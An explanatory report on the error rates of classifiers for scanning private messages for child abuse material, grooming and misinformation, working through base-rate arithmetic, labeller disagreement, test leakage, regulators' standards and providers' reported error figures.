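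People often ask for checks on claims that are true. Wack and Warren examined posts that X users asked Grok to verify in early 2026. Of the 19,042 posts that Grok rated either true or false, it rated 51 per cent true. Grok makes mistakes, but when Wack and Warren tested a sample of the posts with Perplexity's model, it gave the same verdict for about four in five of those Grok had rated true or false. If tiplines receive a similar mix, about half their work is confirming true messages. But only 11 per cent of PolitiFact's verdicts and 29 per cent of Snopes' are "true" or "mostly true", so a program that matches messages to published fact-checks will often find nothing to send back.

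Tiplines also depend on people doubting the messages they receive. Someone who believes a false rumour has little reason to submit it, and may forward it to the family group instead.

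## Why do accuracy figures differ so much?

Published accuracy figures for nudity, grooming and misinformation classifiers range from no better than chance to almost perfect. Differences in software quality explain only part of this range. A tester can get any accuracy from 75 to 99 per cent with the same classifier by changing only the threshold and the share of harmful items in the test.

### One classifier at three thresholds

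Suppose a classifier gives every picture a score between 0 and 1. The scores of benign pictures form a bell curve centred on 0.3, and those of harmful pictures form one centred on 0.6. Both curves have a standard deviation of 0.1, so about two thirds of each group score within 0.1 of its centre. Because the curves overlap, no threshold can separate the two groups completely.

A threshold of 0.5 is two standard deviations above the centre of the benign curve. About 2.3 per cent of a bell curve lies above that point, so the classifier wrongly flags that share of benign pictures. The same threshold is one standard deviation below the centre of the harmful curve, so the classifier catches 84 per cent of harmful pictures. The same calculation gives the other rows of the table.

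| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Accuracy if half the items are harmful | Accuracy if 1% are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 98% | 16% | 91% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 2.3% | 91% | 98% |
| 0.6 | 50% | 0.13% | 75% | 99% |

On the balanced test, accuracy is 91 per cent at thresholds of both 0.4 and 0.5, but the lower threshold produces seven times as many false positives. The last column shows the effect of class balance. At a threshold of 0.6, the classifier misses half of the harmful pictures, yet its accuracy rises from 75 per cent on the balanced test to 99 per cent when harmful pictures are rare.

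Reducing both kinds of error at once requires a classifier whose two curves lie further apart. If the harmful curve were centred on 0.7, a threshold of 0.5 would catch 98 per cent of harmful pictures with the same 2.3 per cent false positive rate.

### How far the labellers agree

Fact-checkers often disagree about what is false, and the people who label CSAM disagree too. In *Gold Standard or Gold-Plated?*, Rottier, van Eeten and Zannettou (2026) measured this disagreement on 2,031 images and videos, using reviewers from the Dutch National Police whose main job is classifying such material. The reviewers agreed on 89.4 per cent of files when they couldn't see earlier verdicts and 97.1 per cent when they could, but the researchers warn that the higher figure may reflect reviewers following their colleagues.

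If one reviewer's labels were the answer key, the other reviewer's accuracy would be 89.4 per cent. A classifier that scored 95 per cent against the same key would match the first reviewer more closely than a trained colleague does, and some of its "errors" would be matters of opinion. The files came from police work, so they probably included many hard cases, whereas reviewers would presumably agree on almost all holiday photos.

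Class balance makes even the 89.4 per cent agreement look better than it is. Rottier and colleagues also report a kappa score of only 0.670, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Together, the two figures imply that the reviewers would have agreed on about 68 per cent of files by chance, as expected if about four fifths of the files fell into one category.

Some disagreements were about age, and others were about whether a pose or camera angle was sexual. Reviewers also applied different thresholds. Some chose "other" unless they were certain the person was a minor, while others accepted weaker evidence.

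Definitions also vary between organisations. Interpol's strictest category covers only real children who appear to be under 13, and one organisation in the study keeps only severe material of children that young. Others use wider legal definitions, which vary by country. A classifier that had perfectly learned one organisation's labels would still appear to make many errors when tested on another's.

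### Whether the test judges a picture, a video or a series

The most common reason for disagreement in the reviewers' follow-up discussion was that a label can depend on more than the picture itself. Under Dutch case law, a picture that looks neutral can count as CSAM if it belongs to a series that contains at least one explicit picture. One reviewer would recognise the series from its setting or logo, while the other judged the picture alone. A classifier that sees one picture at a time can't reproduce labels that depend on the rest of the series.

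When reviewers could not see earlier verdicts, kappa was 0.601 for images and 0.812 for videos. Rottier and colleagues conclude that videos give clearer cues, which is plausible because a video shows more of what is happening. But when reviewers could see earlier verdicts, kappa was higher for images (0.893) than for videos (0.829).

The result also depends on how software combines its judgements. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 1 per cent of single frames and checks 20 frames of a benign video. If one flagged frame is enough to flag the video, the false positive rate for videos could be as high as 18 per cent if the errors are independent. If more than half the frames must be flagged, the rate is practically zero. In practice, neighbouring frames look alike and tend to produce the same errors, so the difference would be smaller. Even so, rates per frame, per video and per conversation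 are not interchangeable.

### Leakage between training and test data

A test is meant to show how a classifier handles material it has not seen. Leakage occurs when information from the test reaches the training process. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (2024) lists several forms. Researchers may fail to separate the training and test sets, leave duplicates in both, use the test data to decide which features the classifier uses, or put material from the same person in both sets. If the classifier is meant to predict the future, training it on material newer than the test items is also leakage.

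If a fifth of the test items are copies of training items, a classifier that gets all the copies right but only 85 per cent of the new items has a measured accuracy of 88 per cent. On a messaging service, where almost nothing is a copy of a training item, its accuracy would drop to 85 per cent or lower.

*Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) collected papers in which researchers had documented failures in their own fields. Leakage was a problem in every case, and six of the papers described more than one type. The survey shows that leakage isn't limited to research on grooming or fake news. Because it covered only known failures, it can't show what share of all studies have the problem.

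### Shortcut learning

A classifier can also succeed for the wrong reason without leakage. *ShortcutProbe* (2025) gives the example of a program that recognises waterbirds by the water behind them. It does well on most photographs but may fail when a waterbird stands on land.

*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) explains how this happens. Training adjusts a classifier to reduce its errors. If most waterbird photographs contain water, detecting water removes most of the errors. Once the classifier labels those photographs correctly and with high confidence, they do little to make it learn about the birds. It then memorises the few exceptions, which doesn't help it classify new ones.

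*Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) measured the effect in programs that recognise sounds. The researchers trained models on recordings that paired one sound with another, such as birds with wind or cars with a man's voice, then tested the models with and without the accompanying sound. Removing it made performance significantly worse for four of the five pairs, all except dogs and clocks.

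*Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) points out that an average can hide such a failure. Suppose 95 per cent of test photographs have the usual background, and the classifier gets 99 per cent of those right but only 40 per cent of the rest. Its overall accuracy is still 96 per cent. In private messages, the photographs it often gets wrong might be those of families whose homes, clothes or skin tones were rare in the training pictures.

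The abuse classifiers that flagged flowers in North Rhine-Westphalia may have learned a shortcut of this kind. Classifiers can avoid individual shortcuts. The dog-and-clock model showed no sign of learning one, and the researchers at NASK dealt with false alarms over hands and beds by adding everyday photographs to the training data. Wilde therefore goes too far, at least for any single shortcut, in arguing that developers will not eliminate false alarms over flowers because they follow from the structure of the problem. Finding all the shortcuts is harder, because many remedies require developers to know in advance which pattern will mislead the classifier, and real pictures may contain a great many such patterns.

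### New periods, languages and platforms

A classifier can become less accurate after training because the material it checks changes, while the classifier stays the same until its developer updates it. Costa, De Paola and colleagues describe this problem in programs that detect intrusions into computer networks. Most of those that use machine learning are designed on the assumption that traffic will stay as it was during training, and they perform worse as it changes. Researchers are therefore increasingly interested in detectors that keep learning while in use.

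If only the share of harmful items changes, accuracy and precision change, but recall and the false positive rate stay the same. Every measure can change if the items themselves change, for example if they include new slang, another language or a new camera filter that the classifier wasn't trained on.

Some classifiers still perform well on new material. *Metadata-Based Detection of Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2020) describes a classifier that reads only file paths, meaning the names of files and folders. Its precision and recall were both above 90 per cent on hard drives that were not used in training. People who collect such files probably name them in similar ways. File names would give the classifier little information on a messaging service, where phones usually name the pictures automatically.

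The University of Bristol researchers interviewed by Safe Online want each evaluation to match the tool's purpose. A tool that passes a test designed for forensic work on seized drives could still be unsuitable for private messages.

Offenders who know a classifier is running may also change their behaviour to evade it, so recall in use can be lower than in a test.

### Can anyone know the error rate for unseen material?

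Wilde argues in Internet Policy Review that nobody can establish a classifier's accuracy on unknown CSAM, because there is no "answer sheet" of confirmed images. In her view, nothing can reduce this problem. She distinguishes it from the problem of scanning everyone, which means that harmful items are rare and false positives numerous. Better models, higher thresholds and more reviewers can reduce that second problem.

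She supports this with a result that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, from work with Alan Turing. The amount of unseen material can be roughly estimated from a sample, but not what that material is. If 50 of 1,000 images are each the only one from their series, Good's method estimates a 5 per cent chance that the next image will come from a series not yet in the sample. The method assumes that the mix of material stays the same, which is doubtful if offenders adapt.

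This is a real limit, but "unknown" means only that nobody has catalogued the image yet. An analyst can still label it, about as reliably as the Dutch reviewers did. Every image on the list of known material was once unknown. In practice, researchers need a fair sample, and there are at least three ways to try to get one.

A developer could freeze a classifier, wait a year, and run it on images that analysts first confirmed during that year. This would measure recall on material that was new to the classifier. But the sample would contain only images that somebody had found. If similar classifiers had found many of them, measured recall would be too high, because images that all the classifiers missed would never have reached an analyst.

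Seized hard drives avoid some of that bias, because investigators can search a whole drive, including unreported files. But suspects whom the police have caught may differ from those they haven't. The file-path classifier shows that tests on seized drives are possible. However, its published precision and recall aren't enough to calculate how often it flags benign files, because that also depends on the share of files that are CSAM. If both figures were exactly 90 per cent, the false positive rate would be 10 per cent if half the files were CSAM, and about 1 per cent if a tenth were.

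The third option is to audit a random sample of private pictures. Wilde writes that measuring specificity, which is 100 per cent minus the false positive rate, requires labelled examples of the new material. But almost everything in a random sample is benign, so simply counting the flags comes very close to the answer:

share flagged = false positive rate + base rate × (recall − false positive rate).

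If one picture in 10,000 is CSAM, correctly flagged CSAM can make up at most 0.01 per cent of the sample. A classifier that flags 1 per cent of the sample must therefore have a false positive rate between 0.99 and 1 per cent, whatever its recall. This calculation doesn't require anyone to look at the pictures. A sample of 100,000 would contain about 1,000 flagged pictures, enough to estimate the rate to within about 6 per cent of its value, provided the pictures came from many different people. Reviewers would need to check the flagged pictures only if the classifier were so good that its false positive rate was close to the base rate.

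Recall is much harder to audit. At the same base rate and 80 per cent recall, one picture in 50,000 would be CSAM that the classifier missed. To find 100 such pictures, reviewers would have to look through about 5 million private ones, which is possible in principle but would itself be a huge intrusion. Wilde is therefore right that nobody has a trustworthy recall figure for unknown CSAM, but wrong to extend the claim to false positives.

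Her practical proposal doesn't depend on the stronger claim. She wants lawmakers to forbid any order to scan for unknown material until someone has registered a plan for testing the classifier. The plan would have to specify who will establish the correct labels, how, and on what schedule.

The missing data is also a problem for critics of scanning. In a letter on the EU proposal, scientists warned of millions of errors a day on a single service, but also said no open and objective evaluation of the tools existed. In its *EU academic letter response*, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection reasonably asked what the estimate was based on. Wilde's model of scanning also relies on assumptions, and in *Encryption Survives. Anonymity Doesn’t*, a post from June 2026, she asked insiders to send her real volumes and false positive rates.

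Even for known material, independent researchers test hash matching on substitute images because they have no access to the database that PhotoDNA uses in practice, Wilde notes in Internet Policy Review. The industry often quotes a rate of one false positive in a trillion, but has published no method for calculating it.

### What the REPHRAIN evaluation could and could not measure

The UK government's *Government funds new tech in the fight against online child abuse* announced £555,000 for the Safety Tech Challenge, which paid for five prototype tools against child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The government asked REPHRAIN, a national research centre for privacy and online harm, to evaluate the tools, which gave Britain a chance to get independent figures. In *Towards a Framework for Evaluating CSAM Prevention and Detection Tools*, Peersman, Tomas Llanos and colleagues (2023) call REPHRAIN's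 work the first independent, public evaluation of automated industry tools for protecting children online.

The team drew up nine groups of criteria, including performance, security, fairness, human rights and users' ability to challenge a decision. Some of their questions are ones any buyer should ask, such as how a developer defines and measures false positives and how realistic the test data is. Slides by Peersman, May-Chahal and colleagues list the evaluators' sources as project descriptions, progress reports every two weeks, a risk register and meetings with the suppliers. The evaluators used these to describe which safeguards each prototype had and which it lacked.

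REPHRAIN's evaluators measured no error rates. Eerke Boiten, a professor at De Montfort University, explained why in *A well-executed exercise in snake oil evaluation* (2023), a guest post on the blog Bentham's Gaze. The evaluators had no access to the code and could not test the software, so they could not assess its effectiveness, robustness or performance at scale, or check figures such as DragonflAI's F1 score. Boiten is openly hostile to the competition, and he had sat on the panel that awarded REPHRAIN its funding. But he concedes that early prototypes could not yet be expected to be effective, robust and able to work at scale.

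The evaluation still found weaknesses that are clear without an error rate. According to Boiten's post, the developers had generally done little to prepare for false positives. They had not considered how many would occur if harmful items were rare, and they offered no clear way to appeal. None of the prototypes could claim to detect new CSAM reliably. Cyacomb's tool matched only known images. SafeToWatch relied on adult material as a stand-in for CSAM, while DragonflAI and T3K combined nudity detection with age estimates from faces. Boiten expected this combination to produce many false positives and to miss abuse whenever no face was visible.

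In the 2025 paper *Weakening end-to-end encryption considered harmful*, two of the evaluators and REPHRAIN's director (Rashid, May-Chahal and Peersman) wrote that there had never been an independent, public evaluation of automated industry tools for online child protection. That contradicts the 2023 report's description of itself, unless an evaluation has to include testing the software. They also expected most false positives to be intimate pictures between consenting adults and innocent family photographs.

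British regulation has not solved this problem. In September 2026, following advice from Ofcom, the government published its *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (CSEA is child sexual exploitation and abuse). Ofcom's draft *Minimum Standards of Accuracy* (2026) set no upper limit on false positives. Instead, an assessor would grade the developer's evidence, giving five points for a robust answer, one for an answer with notable limitations and none for missing or misleading evidence. A tool would need at least 80 per cent of the points for performance metrics, which include the false positive rate, but those points would depend on how well the developer had documented the rate rather than on how low it was.

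MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026) reported that Ofcom had rejected compulsory independent testing for now, on legal, technical and cost grounds. Ofcom notes that it, or a body it appointed, would first have to obtain and maintain suitable test datasets. For CSAM, that would mean keeping a collection of illegal images.

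## How many innocent private messages would be flagged?

At a false positive rate of 1 per cent, nearly every flag on a private messaging service would be wrong because harmful messages are so rare. This would be true even if the classifier caught every harmful message.

### The base-rate calculation

If 10 out of a million private messages are harmful, a classifier with 90 per cent recall and a false positive rate of 1 per cent would flag 9 of them. It would also flag about 10,000 of the 999,990 benign messages. Only 9 of the roughly 10,009 flags would be correct, or fewer than 1 in 1,000.

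In general, if b is the base rate,

precision = b × recall / (b × recall + (1 − b) × false positive rate).

Half of all flags are right when the two terms in the denominator are equal, so the false positive rate must be

b × recall / (1 − b).

In the example this comes to 0.000009, or about 1 in 110,000. The classifier would have to make about 1,100 times fewer false positives than it does at a false positive rate of 1 per cent. For nine flags in ten to be right, the rate would have to fall to 1 in a million.

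The table shows the precision of a classifier with 90 per cent recall. The last column shows the false positive rate at which half of the flags are correct.

| Harmful messages | Precision at 10% false positives | At 1% | At 0.1% | At 0.01% | At 0.001% | Rate for half right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8% | 48% | 90% | 99% | 99.9% | 1 in 110 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9% | 8% | 47% | 90% | 99% | 1 in 1,100 |
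| 1 in 10,000 | 0.09% | 0.9% | 8% | 47% | 90% | 1 in 11,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.009% | 0.09% | 0.9% | 8% | 47% | 1 in 110,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0009% | 0.009% | 0.09% | 0.9% | 8% | 1 in 1.1 million |

Nobody knows which row describes private messages, and the answer will differ between CSAM, grooming and misinformation. Spam is more common than even the top row assumes, at least in some places. Queen Mary University of London's *1 in 10 WhatsApp messages are spam* reports that a tenth of messages were spam in a study of thousands of politically focused WhatsApp groups. At that rate, about 91 per cent of the messages flagged by the classifier in the example would be spam. A spam filter can therefore work well with an error rate that would be far too high for a search for CSAM.

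### Checking the survey's totals

Scheffler and Mayer warn that between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 benign messages could be falsely flagged. They assume that people send 7.5 billion WhatsApp messages a day, which would mean 75 million to 750 million false flags daily. Their phrase "hundreds of millions" fits the upper part of that range.

Their estimate of 135 to 4,500,000 false positives a day from perceptual hashing contains a mistake. They say it is based on the same 7.5 billion messages, but that volume would give 225 to 7,500,000. The estimate uses a 2017 figure of 4.5 billion images a day, which appears in one of their footnotes.

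Images are the better basis because an image hash cannot match a text message. But the change makes hashing look better than it should compared with machine learning. On the same 4.5 billion images, a classifier with a false positive rate of 1 to 10 per cent would wrongly flag 45 million to 450 million. The lowest classifier total is then ten times the highest hashing total, rather than almost seventeen times.

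The 7.5 billion figure is itself much too low. WhatsApp reported 55 billion messages, 4.5 billion photos and 1 billion videos a day in 2017, according to BetaNews' *WhatsApp has 1 billion daily users*. Scheffler and Mayer give no source for their number. They may have misplaced a decimal point, since NDTV reports 75 billion messages for New Year's Eve 2018.

### Daily totals at current volumes

Meta last gave an official figure in 2020, when Mark Zuckerberg told investors that WhatsApp delivered close to 100 billion messages a day. veb.it's *WhatsApp, quanti messaggi si inviano ogni giorno* (2026) cites industry estimates of 140 to 150 billion for 2024 and 2025, which Meta has not confirmed. The table therefore uses 100 billion, with 150 billion as a high estimate. It assumes that photos still make up about 8 per cent of messages, as in 2017. The EU figure covers messages sent and received.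 It comes from *Chat Control or Child Protection?* (Anderson, 2022), a critique of scanning by a Cambridge and Edinburgh computer scientist.

| What the classifier scans | Items a day | False flags at 10% | At 1% | At 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp messages, as the survey assumed | 7.5 billion | 750 million | 75 million | 75,000 |
| WhatsApp messages, official figure | 100 billion | 10 billion | 1 billion | 1 million |
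| WhatsApp messages, high estimate | 150 billion | 15 billion | 1.5 billion | 1.5 million |
| WhatsApp photos | 8 billion | 800 million | 80 million | 80,000 |
| All messages in the EU | 10 billion | 1 billion | 100 million | 100,000 |

WhatsApp has more than three billion users, according to IANS's *WhatsApp's big plan* (2026), so the average user sends about 33 messages a day. At a false positive rate of 1 per cent, the classifier would flag one of their innocent messages about every three days. If moderators spent only ten seconds on each of the billion daily flags, reviewing them all would take about 350,000 people working eight-hour shifts.

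A billion may be too high. Most messages look nothing like harmful ones, so a good classifier could wrongly flag far fewer than 1 per cent of them. At 0.1 per cent, it would wrongly flag 100 million a day.

In their letter on the EU proposal, scientists warned of "millions of errors every day" on a single app. TechCrunch's *EU plan to force messaging apps to scan for child sexual abuse* (2024) reported a similar warning from hundreds of experts. The same arithmetic can test the scientists' warning. Suppose one app carries half of the EU's 10 billion daily messages. Two million errors a day would require a false positive rate of 0.04 per cent if the app scanned everything, or 0.5 per cent if it scanned only photos. Many of the classifiers in published tests do worse than that, so the warning is plausible for machine learning. It would be badly wrong for hash matching at the rate Apple claimed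 for NeuralHash, which would produce about 12 errors a day on the same photos.

### How many flags could people check?

Anderson says a filter needs a false positive rate of at most 0.01 per cent to be deployable and 0.001 per cent to be effective. His group, which has worked on detecting extremism, fraud and spam, found it difficult to get error rates much below 5 to 10 per cent from text alone. Even at 0.001 per cent, moderators in the EU would receive 100,000 innocent messages a day. Britain's National Crime Agency needs 200 staff to triage about that many alerts in a year. At the same pace, the EU would need 73,000 staff, although a moderator could probably dismiss an obvious mistake much faster than an investigator can assess a report.

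Anderson also found a base-rate error in the European Commission's planning. He writes that in an internal paper of June 2022 the Commission assumed 10 per cent false positives and calculated them as 10 per cent of a million true positives, or 100,000. But a false positive rate applies to all benign messages. Ten per cent of 10 billion messages is a billion false alarms a day, or 625 for each of Europe's 1.6 million police officers.

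The Commission may have meant that about one flag in ten would be wrong, in which case its calculation was roughly correct. But it would then have been assuming a precision of about 90 per cent, which would require a false positive rate of about 0.001 per cent if its million true positives were a daily figure.

The Internet Society's *Preemptive Monitoring in End-to-end Encrypted Services* (2024) proposes that a scanning system should not count as technically feasible if it produces more errors than law enforcement can process. This is a sensible test for reports to the police, but it doesn't account for the loss of privacy when moderators read innocent messages before any report is made.

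### Scanning only images, or only some users

A service could reduce false flags by scanning only photos and videos. According to Help Net Security's *Nearly 500 researchers urge EU to rethink controversial CSAM scanning proposal*, a later EU draft left out the text and audio that earlier drafts had covered. Photos and videos made up about a tenth of WhatsApp messages in 2017. If all 10 harmful items in the example were photos or videos, the classifier would still find 9, and its false flags would fall from 10,000 to 1,000. Precision would rise tenfold, but only to 0.9 per cent, and grooming by text would go undetected. The researchers argued that detection would still produce too many errors across hundreds of millions of users.

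Scanning only selected users can help more. Suppose investigators could identify the 1 per cent of users who send half of all harmful messages. In the example, the classifier would scan 10,000 messages, 5 of them harmful. It would find 4 or 5 of these and wrongly flag about 100 others, so about 4 per cent of flags would be correct. On WhatsApp, daily false flags would fall from a billion to 10 million. But the other half of the harmful messages would go unscanned, and the calculation assumes that investigators can identify the right users without first reading their messages.

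Meta says WhatsApp's optional Scam Alert checks only messages from people who are not in the user's contacts, which narrows the scanning without singling out suspects. The same rule for grooming would exempt messages from most parents, coaches and friends. But a groomer may persuade a child to add him as a contact, and Anderson points out that most sexual violence against minors is committed by people they already know. He cites a Canadian survey of 150 people whose abuse had ended up online, in which half of those with a single abuser had been abused by a family member.

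### Requiring several flags

Another safeguard is to act only after a classifier has flagged the same person several times. Whether this works depends on the false positive rate for single messages. The table assumes that a user sends 1,000 benign messages a month, close to the WhatsApp average, and that errors occur at random.

| False positive rate | Average false flags a month | Users with at least one | Users with at least three |
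|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | over 99.9% | 99.7% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 63% | 8% |
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 10% | 0.015% |
| 0.001% | 0.01 | 1% | 0.00002% |

If the false positive rate is 1 per cent, requiring three flags protects almost no innocent users. At 0.01 per cent, it reduces the share of innocent users affected from one in ten to about one in 6,500, though that is still some 460,000 people a month among three billion. The rule also misses more offenders. If the classifier detects 90 per cent of harmful messages, someone who sends exactly three has a 73 per cent chance of getting all three flagged (0.9³), and someone who sends one abuse image will usually escape.

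A service with a false positive rate of 1 per cent could instead require 25 flags a month. Only about 0.005 per cent of innocent users would reach that number by chance, but few offenders would reach it either unless they sent harmful messages nearly every day.

Grooming classifiers can also combine evidence by judging a stretch of conversation at once. Anderson cites work by Brours and Kulsrud in which a program needed 26 to 161 messages on average before it could raise an alarm. Suppose a classifier judges blocks of 100 messages and wrongly flags 0.3 per cent of the blocks, the rate that Street and colleagues measured on whole conversations. The EU's 10 billion daily messages would give 100 million blocks and 300,000 false flags, compared with 100 million false flags from a classifier that wrongly flags 1 per cent of single messages. But moderators who read the flagged blocks would still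 see 30 million innocent messages a day.

### Adding a second classifier or a human check

A system could flag a message only if two classifiers both flag it. If each has 90 per cent recall and a 1 per cent false positive rate, and their errors are independent, together they wrongly flag 0.01 per cent of benign messages. In the example, they find 8 harmful messages and wrongly flag 100 benign ones. Adding a third such classifier would leave about 7 correct flags and one false one.

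The weak point of this argument is its assumption that the two classifiers' errors are independent. If one nudity classifier wrongly flags a bath photograph, another trained on similar pictures probably will too. If the second classifier repeats half of the first one's false positives, 5,000 of the original 10,000 remain, and precision is still below 0.2 per cent. Real second stages can remove even fewer, and KidsNanny's removed hardly any.

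A second check should therefore use different information. Anderson reports that engineers who build social media filters agree that using content alone produces far more errors than combining it with metadata. Combining the two may not help with every task, because content added little to the metadata in Ali and colleagues' study of Instagram conversations.

People can also do the second check. Computer Weekly's summary of an EU draft lists human oversight among the measures to reduce false positives. If reviewers wrongly confirmed 1 per cent of the 10,000 false flags in the example, 100 would remain alongside the 9 correct ones. Reviewers would make far fewer mistakes on pictures of flowers and perhaps more on pictures of teenagers whose age is hard to judge. Human review can save a sender from a false report, but only after a stranger has seen the message.

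### Errors that fall on the same people

All these totals are calculated as if false positives were spread evenly across everyone. Scheffler and Mayer know of no research on how false positives are distributed, but they expect the distribution to be uneven.

If false flags are concentrated among some users, the daily total stays the same, but requiring several flags protects fewer innocent people. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of most people's messages but 18 per cent of those from one user in 20, perhaps because they often send pictures of small children or intimate pictures to a partner. The average is still about 1 per cent, but most users get about one false flag a month while the other 5 per cent get 180. A rule requiring 25 flags would catch about 150 million innocent people, compared with about 140,000 if errors were random.

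Mistaken flags can also cluster within a few minutes. A parent who sends 20 photographs of a toddler in a paddling pool may get 20 flags because the classifier repeats one mistake. A service could count an album as one flag, but an offender who sent a whole collection at once would then also be counted only once.

Errors on widely shared pictures are easier to fix, because a moderator who clears a harmless meme can clear every identical copy. This could save moderators a lot of work if false flags are as concentrated on a few files as correct ones. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, says in *Fact checking of top 9 claims on CSA Regulation* (2023) that six videos accounted for half of the child exploitation content Meta reported in October and November 2020. Family photographs and private conversations are mostly unique, so clearing one would rarely clear others.

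Scheffler and Mayer warn that attackers or protesters could also cause false positives deliberately, by flooding a system with harmless pictures altered to trigger it. Classifiers are in some ways easier to fool than hash matching, because an attacker may only need to test which pictures the classifier flags, rather than know an entry on a secret list.

### Why PhotoDNA caused no flood

In the Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Claims by academic group calling for EU to abandon CSAM-blocking policies*, the charity's IT director compares such an attack to pulling fire alarms, which society punishes without getting rid of fire departments. He also says that critics made the same predictions about PhotoDNA, yet "the false positive apocalypse has never materialized". He argues that radar guns and airport scanners make mistakes too, and that people build procedures around them so that the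 mistakes don't harm the innocent.

PhotoDNA's record is evidence against the most pessimistic estimates for hash matching. At a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, a service with 8 billion photos a day would have 8 million false matches daily, which its reviewers could hardly have overlooked. At 3 in 100 million it would have 240, and few outsiders would hear of them. The absence of any visible sign of millions of false matches suggests that the actual rate is much closer to the second figure. It doesn't show how many smaller mistakes reviewers quietly corrected or passed on. EFF, an American digital rights group, says Irish police confirmed only about a fifth of the reports they received from the US clearing house in 2020 as CSAM. However, EDRi puts the share that was clearly not CSAM at 11 per cent.

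This experience is a poor guide to classifiers, which can flag any picture that resembles what they are searching for. Ordinary families and couples take many such pictures, but very few of them match a fingerprint on a list. The Internet Society expects error rates to be higher for unknown material than for known material, and higher still for grooming. A false positive rate of 1 per cent is about 330,000 times the rate Apple claimed for NeuralHash, and ten times the pessimistic rate for hashing.

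ECLAG's *Myth Busting Facts on EU CSA Regulation* (2023), from a coalition of child-rights organisations, nevertheless lists as a myth the idea that detecting new CSAM will lead to many false positives. A Euronews opinion piece by scientists, *Commissioner Johansson's response to scientists' online privacy concerns goes after straw men* (2023), goes too far the other way in asserting that AI-based detection "will always result in a huge number of false positives". The base-rate calculation doesn't support "always", because the number of false positives depends on an error rate that developers may be able to reduce, though it does show how far they would have to reduce it.

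The Canadian Centre's comparisons to radar guns and airport scanners are more useful as a guide to procedure. Drivers often speed, so radar guns operate at a high base rate. Airport scanners are more like message scanning, because weapons are rare and nearly all alarms are false. Those false alarms are tolerable because an officer can search the bag with the passenger present and settle the matter within minutes. In contrast, a sender whose private message goes to a moderator may never learn of it.

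The Centre also cites Google's Content Safety API as some evidence on classifiers themselves. The tool helps companies find previously unseen abuse images and processes millions of images a year. Companies presumably use it because it finds such images. But WhatsApp users were sharing 4.5 billion photos a day in 2017. At that volume, a false positive rate that causes little trouble on a few million images a year could produce millions of errors a day.

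## What have false reports cost in practice?

In 2021 the EU passed a temporary law, known as the interim regulation, that let messaging and webmail providers voluntarily scan for child sexual abuse. Those that did had to report their error rates each year. Between 2022 and 2024, Meta alone restored about 17,000 items from chats involving EU users that it had acted against as child sexual abuse material. But no provider submitted a false positive rate, so the reports can't directly confirm or refute the warning that classifiers could expose between one in 100 and one in 10 benign messages.

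### The providers' error figures

The European Commission's *Report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2025) covers five providers, including Yubo, a French social app popular with teenagers. The providers calculated their error figures in different ways.

| Provider | CSAM or grooming found in the EU, 2023 | 2024 | Reported error, 2023 | 2024 | What the error figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
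| Google | 1,558 items | 1,824 items | 1.14% | 0.54% | Flagged items that reviewers did not confirm |
| LinkedIn | 2 items | 1 item | 0% | 0% | Appeals that led to a reversal |
| Meta | 3.6 million items | 1.5 million items | 0.32% | 0.12% | Items restored after an appeal, as a share of all items acted against |
| Microsoft | over 9,000 items | over 5,800 items | – | – | Too little data, according to Microsoft |
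| Yubo | 7,720 cases | 4,484 cases | 20% | 13% | Flagged cases in which moderators took no action |

Google's 1.14 per cent means that reviewers rejected 18 of the 1,576 items that hash matching had flagged. This is a share of flagged items, not a false positive rate. Nobody outside Google can work out the false positive rate, because Google did not submit the number of items it scanned. LinkedIn's 0 per cent comes from dividing zero reversals by zero appeals, so it is not a measurement.

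Yubo's figures are also shares of flags, and are the only ones in the table limited to new CSAM and grooming. The fall from 20 to 13 per cent could be due to better software, a higher threshold or more active moderators. Elsewhere in its report, the Commission gives Yubo's grooming detection an "accuracy rate" of 87 per cent. It explains that moderators confirmed 87 of every 100 flagged conversations, so this rate is precision. The 88 per cent accuracy that the Commission attributed to Microsoft's grooming tool in 2022 may well be precision too.

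The Commission also confuses precision with the false positive rate when it writes that Thorn's classifier, with 99 per cent precision, has a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent. With 90 per cent recall, both figures can be true only if about a tenth of the test items are CSAM. In both 2023 and 2024, Microsoft identified only 0.00027 per cent of the items it processed worldwide as CSAM, or about one in 370,000. The true share must be somewhat higher, since Microsoft could count only what it found. But if it is close to that, a classifier with 90 per cent recall and a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent would be right about once in every 400 flags.

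The Commission quotes a false positive rate of at most 1 in 50 billion for PhotoDNA. At that rate, Microsoft's 2023 volume of 11.7 billion items would produce one false match about every four years. Google's 18 rejected matches don't disprove the claim, because Google also uses other matching tools. A reviewer can also reject a correctly matched picture, for example because it should never have been on the list.

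### What appeals reveal

Meta's figures count only the mistakes that a user appealed and Meta then corrected, so they depend on how many people appeal. The 2021 and 2022 figures in this table come from the European Commission's *Report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2023).

| Year | Meta acted against | Appeals | Restored | Share of appeals that succeeded | Share of all actions reversed |
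|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 (from 8 November) | 340,000 accounts | 4,900 | 207 | 4.2% | 0.06% |
| 2022 | 6.6 million items | 29,000 | 3,700 | 12.8% | 0.06% |
| 2023 | 3.6 million items | 254,500 | 11,600 | 4.6% | 0.32% |
| 2024 | 1.5 million items | 76,900 | 1,800 | 2.3% | 0.12% |

Users appealed against 0.4 per cent of Meta's actions in 2022 and 7 per cent in 2023. The share of actions that Meta reversed rose more than fivefold, but this may be because more users appealed, not because the software got worse. If Meta had wronged users who did not appeal as often as those who did, it would have made more than 800,000 mistakes in 2022, not just the 3,700 it reversed. That estimate is surely too high, since guilty users have good reason not to appeal. The real number could still be several times 3,700, because some innocent users will have given up or never noticed the action.

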